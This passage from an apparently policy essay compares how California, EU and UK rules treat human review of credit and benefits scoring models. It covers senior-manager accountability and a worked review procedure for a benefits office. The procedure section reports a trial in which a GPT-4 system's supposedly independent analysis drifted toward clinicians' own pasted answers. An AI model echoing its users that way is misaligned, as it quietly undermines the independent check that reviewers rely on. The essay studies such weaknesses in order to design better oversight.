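In California, the officer appears to meet all three parts of the test. The score is therefore not automated decision-making technology, and the florist has no right under these rules to advance notice, an opt-out or an explanation of how the score worked. Federal credit law still lets her ask for the main reasons for the refusal.

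In the EU, the officer's review probably means that the lender did not make a solely automated decision. But the 97 refusals are strong evidence that the lender draws heavily on the score, so under SCHUFA the scoring company may have made a solely automated decision. If so, the company needs a legal basis under Article 22, and the florist can ask it how it used her data. She may also be able to have a person at the company reconsider the score, which could help if, for example, the model had treated a seasonal dip in flower sales as a sign of a failing business.

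| What the lender does | California | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses everyone below 600 | Automated decision | Automated decision |
| An officer confirms each refusal in 40 seconds | Automated, on the agency's interpretation | Very likely automated |
| An officer studies each file and refuses 97 in 100 low scorers | Not automated | The score is probably an automated decision by the scoring company |
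| An officer studies each file and refuses 60 in 100 low scorers | Not automated | Probably not automated |

The California and EU tests give different results when a capable officer nearly always follows the score. California's test depends on what the officer knew and did, while the EU court considered how much the score affected the decision. The difference might be smaller if the lender calculated the score itself. In SCHUFA, an outside agency calculated it, and the court reasoned partly that the lender couldn't explain the score. That argument is weaker when the lender owns the model.

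Once its rules apply, the AI Act would classify the scoring system as high-risk in all four situations, because classification depends on the system's purpose. The lender could not avoid Article 26 by saying that a loan officer was involved. It would have to show that he was competent and had the necessary authority and support.

If very few people who score below 600 can repay, a careful officer should refuse most of them, so a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the process is bad. Under the EU approach, such refusals are allowed, but the florist gets a chance to show that she is one of the exceptions.

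### Whether a nominal reviewer is a way out

The version of the rules that California formally proposed in November 2024 would have covered the florist, because it applied to tools whose output was "a key factor in a human's decisionmaking". The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after businesses complained that it was too broad. The agency said that it wanted to focus on higher-risk uses, simplify compliance and align with other jurisdictions, and that it might revisit the definition.

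EPIC, a Washington privacy group, argues in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025) that businesses will now exempt themselves from the rules. A firm could assign an untrained or overworked reviewer, call that human involvement and wait to see whether anyone objects. EPIC wanted the rules to cover tools that "assist or replace" human decisions, much as Canada's directive does. Lawyers writing in The National Law Review already describe a "human involvement" exception that lets companies avoid "burdensome compliance activities", although they also stress that reviewers must be trained and must actively analyse the output.

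EPIC's main precedent is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish bias audits of certain hiring tools. The law applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, the most important one, or able to override other conclusions, including a human's. Employers decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets this test. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. Some of the others may have used no such tool, some may have decided that their recruiters' judgment counted for more than the tool's output, and some may have ignored the law. As outsiders, the researchers couldn't tell which employers belonged to which group, and a regulator would struggle to do so without demanding internal records.

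California's agency rejects the comparison. It told critics that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage", because treating an automated decision as a human one would break the law. It calls the test a "performance-based standard", meaning that it depends on what the reviewer does, whatever her job title. This is a good answer to the claim that the text permits sham review, but a weaker one to EPIC's practical point that the agency may never find out about such reviews.

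An applicant who receives no notice is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about. A business that considers its tool exempt may also skip the risk assessment required for automated decisions, unless another part of the rules calls for one. Even businesses that do assessments send the agency only summary information and a sworn statement each year. The agency can demand the full report within 30 days, but it first needs a reason to ask for it.

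European law puts more of the burden on the company, since the GDPR requires organisations to be able to demonstrate that they comply. This helped a group of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had made the decisions, and a Dutch court accepted this in 2021. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role had been little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts. The case shows that courts can examine whether a nominal reviewer had a real role in a decision, although the drivers had to appeal to get this result.

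Colorado's privacy rules distinguish processing that a person merely reviews from processing in which a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and can change the result. For certain important decisions, people can opt out of processing that is merely reviewed, just as they can when no human is involved. A business therefore gains nothing by adding a token reviewer, provided someone can tell token review from meaningful review.

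Even a real reviewer may not give the florist much protection. In the mammogram experiment, very experienced radiologists did much worse when the suggested rating was wrong. They would probably still have passed California's test, since they had expertise, the scan itself and freedom to disagree. Under a rule based only on the reviewer, their ratings would count as human decisions, however much the suggestions had influenced them.

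## Attaching a senior person's name to an AI system

The florist's loan officer answers, at most, for one refusal. Other people chose the scoring model, set the cut-off at 600 and decided how many files he should finish in a day. Some institutions require a named senior person, called an accountable official, to answer for choices like these. She has to explain why the firm uses the model, how it checks the results, and whether staff have what they need to interpret the scores properly.

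The fullest example is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms. The FCA runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. According to the PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the regime was a response to the financial crisis. A parliamentary commission had found in 2013 that top bankers escaped blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, an instance of the problem of many hands.

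### What a senior manager signs up to

The regime has three parts, as National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) explains. Regulators approve people for the most senior roles before they start. Firms certify each year that staff are fit for other roles that could cause significant harm. Basic conduct rules apply to almost everyone, including the loan officer.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business she answers for. Larger firms also keep a map showing how these responsibilities fit together. If something goes wrong with mortgage complaints, the regulator can look up who was responsible for them.

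There is no senior role specifically for AI, and the regulators have said they don't want one. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall on the chief operations officer, who normally runs a firm's technology, and the chief risk officer. But it thinks the head of a business area, such as lending or insurance claims, is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to either of them.

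A regulator can't punish a senior manager merely because her name is on the statement. Under the duty of responsibility, it must prove that she was a senior manager at the time, that the firm broke a regulatory requirement, that the breach happened in an area she was responsible for, and that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Parliament originally wanted managers to prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea in 2016. A regulator can also act against a manager who breaks the conduct rules. In those cases it looks for personal culpability, meaning conduct that was deliberate or below a reasonable standard.

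Addleshaw Goddard tests this on a hypothetical AI tool that did well in a pilot. A manager approves it after advisers warn that it may sometimes behave unexpectedly, and adds imperfect safeguards. Customers then get decisions in two days instead of a month, and 95% get the same result as before. The other 5% suffer serious harm. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally culpable, but calls the matter arguable.

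The manager's responsibility would depend a good deal on facts the example leaves out. A 5% failure rate across 100,000 cases would affect 5,000 people, and a manager who found the failures after the first fifty would be in a very different position from one who learned of them from a newspaper.

### A faulty credit model

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications for personal loans each month, 1,000 of them from self-employed people, and refuses 30% of both the self-employed applicants and the rest. In March the outside supplier updates the scoring model, which now treats uneven monthly income as a sign of risk. The bank starts refusing 45% of self-employed applicants.

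That is 150 extra refusals a month, but the overall refusal rate rises only from 30% to 31.5%. The monthly report to managers shows only the overall rate and raises an alert if it moves by more than two percentage points, so it raises none. By the end of August, 900 more self-employed people have been refused than under the old version. Records from other lenders later show that most of those who borrowed elsewhere repaid.

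The loan officers saw a run of low scores and refused the applicants, as their guidance recommended. Three senior managers have some responsibility for what happened. The head of lending's statement covers loan applications, the chief operations officer's covers technology and suppliers, and the chief risk officer's covers the rules for managing models.

The regulator would first have to show that the bank broke a requirement. A wrong score is probably not a breach in itself, but failing to monitor how the model treated different groups of customers could be, because the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

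It would then examine what each manager did. The head of lending might have asked for test results by type of employment, required the supplier to give notice of updates, and suspended the model within days of the first credible complaint. If the supplier had made the change without telling anyone, she would have a good defence. The case against her would be much stronger if a colleague had warned her in January that the monthly report could hide problems in small groups, and she had approved it anyway. The harm to the 900 people is the same in both cases, so its severity cannot determine whether she deserves a penalty.

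The head of lending's explanation would not help a refused applicant who wants to know why an officer thought that *his* score of 540 outweighed three years of healthy accounts. Only the officer can explain that, though the head of lending should answer for whether the bank gave the officer the means to explain it.

### Model owners and validators

Banks have another way of assigning named people to models, which predates most of their use of AI. In model-risk management, a model's owner is responsible for how the bank develops and uses it. An independent validator, who did not build the model and doesn't depend on its success, looks for flaws in it.

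American regulators set out the best-known version in 2011, in guidance called SR 11-7. They asked for "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find a model's weaknesses and enough influence to get them fixed. Validators check whether the model's design makes sense, monitor whether it still works as intended, and compare its predictions with what happened.

In the bank's case, a validator might find that the model predicted 40 defaults among 1,000 approved borrowers and that 42 occurred. This is reassuring about the people the bank approved, but it doesn't show whether the model was right about the self-employed applicants it refused, since people who never received a loan can't default on it. The bank could use records from other lenders, or approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and see how many repay. As with the benefit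 claims that a model doesn't flag, collecting the missing evidence costs money, and the validator needs someone senior to approve the spending.

The Federal Reserve and the other federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 in April 2026 with revised guidance that excludes generative AI and AI agents. The guidance therefore still covers an American bank's conventional credit model but not a chatbot that summarises the same applicant's file, even though the summary could sway the officer just as much.

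The PRA asks banks covered by its model-risk principles, SS1/23, to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk. UK regulators consider that these principles already apply to AI, according to Addleshaw Goddard. The best thing about the arrangement is probably that it connects the validator's warning to a person the regulator can sanction, since a manager risks fairly little by ignoring a validator who has only the manager's goodwill to rely on.

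### Governance that arrives after the system

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) called for clearer guidance from the FCA. As Addleshaw Goddard summarises it, the committee of MPs wanted the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers when AI harms customers. On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice, including 20 short case studies. The examples are illustrative and create no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

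Firms that had added governance only after deployment were among the main examples of poor practice. National Law Review reports that this retrofitting left gaps in accountability, and that some firms also had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, so they lacked the records to reconstruct what they had done. A senior manager who takes over such a system can change the monitoring from then on, but she can't explain test results that nobody produced. She was also not responsible for the months when the system ran without an owner, and perhaps nobody was.

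One firm did better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). Other firms failed to adapt their monitoring as their systems changed, much as the bank's monthly report missed the March update. Some accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them.

The FCA considers it good practice for senior managers to take responsibility for the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). They need not be technical experts, but must understand enough to challenge what they are told. A firm should be able to say who oversees a model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying it. The FCA also expects compliance, risk and audit staff to have the authority to intervene.

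The regulator's view of human review is a little like Green's. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the regulator's warning that manual checks can create false comfort while the underlying problem remains. If people keep having to protect customers from a model's mistakes, the firm should consider changing the model or the way it is used. A senior manager therefore cannot discharge her duty just by putting a reviewer at the end of the process.

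The examples still leave the committee's question largely open. They show that a manager should test a supplier's assurances, but not how much testing is enough when the supplier won't reveal how its model works. The lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains in *AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the examples do little to clarify what the regulator expects. The FCA argues that firms and uses differ too much for a single standard. That is true, but a manager facing a possible fine would presumably still find it useful to have a few more worked cases that include the regulator's verdict.

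Firms have not asked for a different regime. According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the Mills Review, which the FCA commissioned on the future of AI in retail finance, reported in July 2026 that no respondent wanted to change the accountability model. Firms have an obvious interest in avoiding new rules, which weakens this as evidence for the current model. The review found the regime robust where AI supports people's decisions, and called for the FCA to clarify how it applies as systems become more autonomous. CMS's *The Mills Review* identifies the meaning of "reasonable steps" as an open question.

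### The proposed reforms

The regulators are trying to make the regime cheaper. On 22 October 2026, three days after the FCA published its examples, they proposed a second round of reforms. The consultation is open until 22 January 2027. According to Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026), the FCA expects to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and bring them into force in the second half, provided that Parliament has passed the Financial Services and Markets Bill by then.

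None of the proposals is about AI, but several would change who answers for it.

| Proposal | Likely effect on accountability for AI |
|---|---|
| Abolish SMF18, a catch-all senior role | If a firm's head of data or AI holds this role, another senior manager must take over the responsibility |
| Allow more delegation and layers of management | The named person may be further from the system |
| Stop sending the regulator changes to statements of responsibilities | The regulator must ask the firm who was responsible at the time |
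| End the certification regime | Firms would no longer certify the staff who approve trading algorithms, among others |
| Remove nine of the responsibilities that firms must allocate | Little direct effect, since none of them is specifically for AI |

The combination of the first two changes matters most. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) explains that firms would reallocate the responsibilities of people in SMF18 roles, and that new provisions would let senior managers rely more on delegation and reporting to show that they are in control. A chief operations officer might then be responsible for forty AI systems through three layers of staff. The regulators see SMF18 as overused, and having fewer senior managers could make responsibility clearer. But formal responsibility for the credit model would pass from someone who knows it well to someone who receives a one-page report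 on it each quarter.

The change to statements is less worrying. Firms would have to keep old versions for six years, according to National Law Review (2026), so an investigator could still find out who was responsible for the credit model in March. But the regulator would no longer receive its own copy of each change as it happened, which it could have used to check the firm's version.

Ending certification would affect about 139,000 people, according to Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026). Certification ties the approval and monitoring of trading algorithms to named staff well below board level, which is close to what a firm might want for other AI systems. Without it, firms would still have to employ competent staff, and the conduct rules would remain. Firms could also keep naming the person who approves each algorithm, but this would be voluntary.

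### Chief AI officers and other officials

Governments also name senior people, but usually for narrower purposes and with milder consequences.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) requires federal agencies to have a chief AI officer. It also sets minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators, human oversight and a way to appeal. A use can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards by adding a nominal reviewer, as businesses in California may be able to do. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

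The chief AI officer promotes the use of AI across the agency and can also waive a safeguard for a particular system if she gives written reasons. Holding both roles invites a conflict of interest, similar to the one a bank avoids by not letting a model's owner act as its validator. The memorandum partly guards against this by requiring agencies to report waivers and to have someone who didn't develop the system review the impact assessment. The officer answers to the head of the agency and, for waivers, to the budget office, but no outside regulator can fine her for failing to take reasonable steps.

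Australia's accountable officials originally had a narrower role than their title suggests. Under the first version of the government's policy on responsible AI, which took effect in September 2024, they were accountable for implementing the policy in their agency, but under the accompanying standard this did not make them responsible for the agency's individual uses of AI. The second version, in effect since December 2025, adds accountable owners for individual uses within its scope. A welfare agency should therefore have an official who can explain why it uses a particular model to select claims, as well as one who can explain its AI policy.

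The UK government has long appointed senior responsible owners for projects. Owners of the largest projects receive an appointment letter and can be called before a parliamentary select committee, a forum in Bovens's terms, to explain their own decisions. The government's standard for publishing information about algorithmic tools also includes an entry for the senior responsible owner, but being named there doesn't by itself give the owner the same direct duty to Parliament. For a smaller tool, MPs would normally question the minister or the permanent secretary. For example, they might question the DWP's Dame Sarah Healey about the Universal Credit model.

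A project's owner tends to be responsible for delivering it. If a benefits model launches on time and within budget, the project team may disband just as caseworkers begin to interpret its selections. Someone then has to take over responsibility for the model in use, and the handover should be dated and signed.

### Whether a name helps

A regime like the SMCR is designed to hold executives responsible for decisions they make, such as naviHealth's target for matching the tool's predictions, so it can apply even if the named executive knows nothing about individual readings. Thompson's proposal for overseers rests on the same reasoning. An executive could be excused for not knowing about a particular patient, but not for failing to find out how often physicians overruled the case managers, since she could have asked.

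A chief AI officer may create a different problem by becoming the person everyone else defers to. A head of benefits can approve a system because "the AI office cleared it", while the AI office has checked only its security and accuracy and assumed that the benefits department would decide what a flag should lead to. The UK approach of making each business head responsible for AI in her own area reduces this risk but creates overlapping responsibilities, as in the bank with three senior managers. Australia's approach of naming a separate owner for each use is a reasonable compromise. Neither approach has much of a track record yet.

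Personal liability may also make managers collect documents to protect themselves. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the Treasury Committee appears to have heard evidence that uncertainty about liability may be holding back AI adoption. It is hard to tell from the cost of the existing regime how much of this defensive paperwork senior managers produce. According to Katten, the FCA puts firms' annual compliance costs at £434.5 million and expects the reforms to cut them by about 53%, or roughly £230 million, but the largest quantified saving, £133 million, comes from ending certification.

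The best available test of defensive paperwork predates the current wave of AI. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer platform run by a sister company, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the supplier properly. Abarca had a letter from the supplier confirming that it was ready, but the PRA found that he should have questioned the basis for the letter, which relied partly on subcontractors' expectations about work they had not finished.

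A senior manager who files an AI supplier's assurance about accuracy and asks nothing further is in a rather similar position to Abarca. The letter didn't protect him, but a record of the questions he should have put to the supplier might have. This partly answers the criticism that liability only produces paperwork, though a single fine, imposed five years after the event, can't show how most managers respond.

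Penalties against individuals under the regime have been rare, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that most of the enforcement history predates AI. *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* (Davidson, 2026) reports that lawyers now expect the FCA to take action over firms' failings with AI, though these lawyers stand to gain work advising clients if it does. Until a regulator brings such a case, a head of lending has to guess from a case about a failed computer migration how closely she is supposed to question the supplier of a credit model.

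## Designing a review that can be checked afterwards

A head of lending needs a review procedure that leaves evidence, because she can't show a regulator that her officers interpret scores properly just by saying that they do. The manager of a benefits office needs one for the same reason. In a good procedure, someone routes the case to a reviewer, who makes a first judgement before seeing the output, then writes down what the output means, decides the case and files a record. Other people can then audit the record or use it in an appeal.

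Suppose a benefits office uses a model to look for income that claimants haven't reported. In May a school cook received £1,150 in her bank account and didn't report it. The model gives her claim a score of 0.78 and the label "high risk: undeclared earnings".

### Which cases reach a reviewer

The office sends every claim scoring above 0.70 to a reviewer, so the cook's claim goes into the queue. Offices that use language models often do the reverse and send a person the outputs for which the model's confidence seems lowest. A November 2026 study suggests that this can fail badly without anyone noticing.

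Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions that MPs had put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. She compared eight configurations, which varied in details such as whether the prompt included examples or asked the model to reason first. The configurations were about equally accurate against human coders, at 68.2% to 70.3%. But a rule sending every output with a score below 0.99 to a human would have sent 0.9% of outputs to review under one configuration and 41.0% under another.

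In the default configuration, the rule worked fairly well. It flagged 36% of outputs for review, and the model was right on 83.6% of the rest, compared with 69.6% overall. When the model reasoned step by step, the rule flagged only 0.9%, and accuracy on the rest was 68.7%, almost exactly the overall figure. Nearly all of the wrong answers would have gone unreviewed. This may be partly because the score came from a point in the output before the model had reached its final answer, so it may not have measured confidence in that answer. An office could easily take its score too early in the same way.

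If people reviewed only the cases on which several configurations disagree, they would miss any errors that all the configurations share. All eight agreed on a label for 191 questions, but the human coders had chosen a different one. Reviewers would not have seen these questions, although the coders may have been wrong about some of them.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone watches many results and changes the system. The routing rule belongs to systemic oversight and needs its own named person, who should retest it whenever the model or the prompt changes.

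### Forty-two seconds a case

The routing rule also determines how many reviewers the office needs. If the office produced 1,000 outputs a day, 9 would go to review at Yorke's lowest rate and 410 at her highest. At ten minutes each, the 9 reviews would take an hour and a half in total, and the 410 would take ten people a full day.

A reviewer who has to finish 600 cases in a seven-hour day has 42 seconds for each, with no breaks, which isn't long enough to read the cook's bank statement. At ten minutes a case, she could do 42 in a day. All 600 would take 100 hours, so finishing them in one day would require 15 reviewers.

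An office with only five reviewers has 35 hours. It could spend three and a half minutes on each of the 600 cases, or it could study 210 properly. It would then have to delay the other 390 or treat them as automated decisions, with whatever safeguards the law requires. Managers will probably prefer the first option because it lets them say that a human reviewed every case. Studying 210 properly is more honest and leaves some records worth auditing.

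### A first judgement before the output

The reviewer reads the cook's file and writes a provisional view before she sees the score. This fails if she receives only high-scoring claims, because she can then infer that the model scored the file highly. The office can prevent this by mixing in the random sample of low-scoring claims that it needs anyway to find out what the model misses. Adding 65 such claims to the 135 flagged claims in the earlier example would increase the work by about half.

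Experiments in which people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output have had modest results. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI help. Those who saw the AI's findings from the start agreed with 71% of the problems it flagged, compared with 65% for those who had to make a diagnosis first. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% and 90%. Where the correct answer was most certain, judging first seemed to improve accuracy slightly when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and reduce it slightly when the AI was right (94% against 96%).

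The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's output rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of their 10,560 judgements, and those 70 were about 5% of the judgements that conflicted with the AI. So judging first protects people from bad advice partly by making them less likely to follow any advice, including good advice.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 American clinicians used a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who judged diagnostic cases before seeing the AI's advice scored 82%, and those who saw the advice first scored 85%, a difference that was not significant. However, those who saw the advice first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Clinicians who had judged first still benefited from the advice. After they saw it, their scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell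 in 12.

Judging first took 688 seconds a case, compared with 631 otherwise, a difference that could have been due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant. If the same gap applied in an office handling 600 benefit claims a day, the office would need about 15 more hours of review time a day, or just over two more reviewers.

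In the trial, clinicians pasted their own answers into the system, and its supposedly independent analysis seemed to move closer to those answers, despite instructions to analyse the case first. The office should therefore generate and store the output before the reviewer types anything.

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice is one of several "cognitive forcing" techniques, which interrupt people before they can accept advice automatically. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, the strictest techniques improved decisions most but frustrated users. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three such techniques failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

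On this evidence, an office shouldn't expect a first judgement to make its decisions much more accurate. The better reason to require one is that an auditor can then tell whether the output changed the reviewer's mind.

### Showing the output

The next screen shows the cook's score and label. Benk and Miller found that a recommendation can change how much evidence a person requires, and the design of the label matters too. In *Who Goes First?*, the radiologists saw the AI's confidence in each finding, plus a red triangle if it was 60% or higher. Among those who saw this from the start, 20% identified a finding when the confidence was just below the cut-off (55–59%), and 48% did when it was just above (60–65%). Among those who made their own judgement first, the figures were 25% and 40%.

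A few points of confidence can't easily account for a jump that large, so the triangle must have caused much of it, even though the number was next to it. Printing "0.78" beside "high risk" probably won't cancel out the label's effect either. The cook's reviewer would be better off with a screen that showed "unexplained deposit, 9 May; about three in ten of these flags are right".

Naming the deposit is a simple explanation, and the evidence on explanations is more encouraging than it used to be. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation, and the improvement was larger when the AI gave explanations. But where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

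The result for explanations is exploratory, since experiments that included them may have differed in other ways. It also concerns overall performance, so an explanation could raise the average by persuading people to accept good advice and still make wrong advice harder to spot. But the Stanford analysis that Spatola cites found that explanations are most likely to reduce over-reliance when they are easy to check, and a reviewer can check a dated deposit in seconds.

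### Writing down what it means

The reviewer now writes what she thinks the output shows about the cook. Requiring written reasons has some of the strongest evidence of any remedy, though it comes from students. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) gave university students eight AI suggestions for improving their own writing. Four were deliberately flawed, including one that cited invented research. The main comparison involved 129 students, about half of whom had to justify each decision to accept or reject a suggestion.

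| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Median time for all eight, leaving out students who accepted everything | 120.5 seconds | 296.6 seconds |

The rise for sound suggestions could be chance, but the requirement clearly did not make students reject everything. It increased the time they spent on each suggestion from about 15 seconds to about 37. In an office that allows 42 seconds a case, the extra 22 seconds would take up about half the time.

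Students who had to give reasons still accepted two in five flawed suggestions, and many of their reasons were thin. One student's reason for accepting the invented research was "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same reason, "Not really necessary". They were right to reject the suggestions, but an auditor could learn nothing from that reason. Reviewers might give better answers on a form where they had to state which document supports the reading and what would count against it, though Tao and colleagues didn't test one.

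Given Sterz and colleagues' warning about override reports, the office should ask for reasons for agreement as well as disagreement.

### The decision and the second reader

The reviewer phones the cook, who says that she sold a car to her brother and sends a receipt. The payment continues.

This step can fail if rejecting the flag takes even a few more clicks than confirming it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. If reviewers could confirm the flag with one click but needed a supervisor's signature to reject it, some would dismiss the receipt as unconvincing and confirm the flag.

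For serious decisions, an office might add a second human reviewer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied an arrangement in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. The study used ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and the risk of rearrest. The arrangement was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving one person the AI's advice.

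Having a second person review only the cases where the first person and the AI disagreed came out ahead overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, but it was about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. If the first person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody looks again. When they disagreed and the AI was wrong, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. By comparison, people who started with the right answer and had the AI as an adviser kept their answer 80% of the time.

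The second person was needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data. For 600 cases at ten minutes each, that would mean three to seven more reviewers. Berger and colleagues recombined decisions that people had already made, so the arrangement has not yet been tested on live cases. An office that mainly wants to avoid stopping someone's payment by mistake might do better to send every proposed stoppage to a second reader, even when the first reader and the model agree.

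### What the record contains

The reviewer's record of the cook's claim could look like this.

| Entry | Claim 4471, 3 June |
|---|---|
| Model version and routing | Income model 3.2. Sent for review because the score was above 0.70. |
| Inputs shown | Reported earnings and bank statements for April and May. The model had no notes of phone calls. |
| First judgement, before the output | "Probably correct. The £1,150 on 9 May needs explaining." |
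| Output | "High risk (0.78): undeclared earnings" |
| Reading in the reviewer's own words | "The model has picked up the deposit but can't tell wages from other money. About three in ten of these flags are right." |
| Contrary evidence | "The amount is close to a month's pay in her last job. The buyer was her brother, so he isn't an independent witness." |
| Reasons for agreeing or disagreeing | "I disagree with the flag. She sent a receipt for a car sold on 8 May for £1,150, and her employer reported no extra pay." |
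| Decision | Payment continues. |
| Name and time taken | R. Patel, 14 minutes including the call |

Software can fill in the model version, inputs, output and time. Patel has to write the rest. The office should lock each entry once she moves on, so that she can't change her first judgement after seeing the score. "Contrary evidence" means evidence against her own reading, whichever side she takes. This entry is the most likely to be left blank, and an appeal officer will want to read it first.

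The benefits office has to keep the output itself, because it may not be able to reproduce it. When Yorke, who studies assurance, ran one configuration five times without changing anything, 65 of the 1,200 questions received a different label at least once. She had also called the model by a general name, which lets the supplier substitute a newer version, so she couldn't separate the effects of her settings from any changes in the model over five months. She also lost the raw outputs of her first experiment when the cloud storage holding them was deleted.

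Patel's record doesn't explain what "Income model 3.2" was, so an auditor also needs a second file about the system. Caputo (2026) calls this file a Model and System Dossier in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* and proposes that it cover the system's purpose, data, test results, monitoring, owner and every change to it. Yorke suggests a shorter assurance record that would include the review rule and the person responsible for assessing it, but hasn't tested whether it helps.

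The case record needs Patel's name as well as her job title. Yorke notes that the UK's public transparency records are meant to give an accountable role, not an individual. That is reasonable for a public register, but several people may have held Patel's job by the time a tribunal asks about the receipt. The entry should also point to the receipt itself, not to an AI summary of it, as in the American intelligence rules on sourcing.

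### Why override rates mislead

Patel's decision counts as one override. Override rates are a poor measure of review quality, although managers like them because software can calculate them automatically. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and three reviewers each override 50.

| Reviewer | Override rate | Wrong outputs caught | Correct outputs overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides at random | 5% | 2.5 on average | 47.5 on average |
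| Has fairly good judgement | 5% | 30 | 20 |
| Makes no mistakes | 5% | 50 | 0 |

The reviewer who overrides at random catches only about 2.5 errors because just one output in twenty is wrong. Claimants would have been better off without her review, even though her override rate matches the model's error rate.

In an article first published in February 2026, Caputo proposes that agencies use random audits to detect excessive agreement between their officials and AI, such as approvals too fast for anyone to have checked the case. Agencies would also monitor how often officials override the AI, and treat never overriding it, or seeming to do so at random, as evidence that there is no meaningful oversight. Officials would have to give reasons for the highest-stakes decisions.

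The speed test is a good one, since nobody can read a forty-page file in 42 seconds. The override test is weaker, because an auditor can't distinguish random overrides from good ones without knowing which outputs were wrong, and an official who never overrides may have had no errors to find. If 5% of outputs are wrong, an official who reviews 42 cases in a day has about a 12% chance of seeing no errors that day. A year without any overrides would be much more suspicious.

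Caputo makes a legal argument and reports no trial of these audits. The audits might make officials more careful, or might lead them to override a few cases a week for appearances. Yorke tested which outputs would reach a reviewer but didn't observe any reviewers. So neither shows whether a person who receives the right case and expects an audit catches more errors.

### Planted errors

The office can measure this directly by slipping test cases with known errors into the queue. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50, her detection rate is 60%. Because 50 is a small number, the 95% interval is wide:

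0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.60 ± 0.14

Her true catch rate for errors like these is therefore probably between 46% and 74%. This is enough to conclude that she misses a substantial share of errors, but not that she is worse than a colleague who caught 34. With 200 test cases and the same 60%, the interval would narrow to about 53% to 67%. Few offices could spare the time to test each person on 200 cases, since even 50 take over eight hours at ten minutes each, but a team could share the 200 to test the procedure as a whole.

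The office also needs to plant correct cases, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every error. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) makes this argument for testing chatbots, and it also applies to human reviewers. In a small trial on chemistry results, ChatGPT at first noticed three of five planted faults but also raised speculative doubts about the correct results.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score educational videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores in front of them. The participants were told to verify the AI's scores, not copy them. The researchers had altered some of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. Participants caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the sound scores. A reviewer with the same rates who checked 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, would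 catch 22 errors and object to 95 correct outputs.

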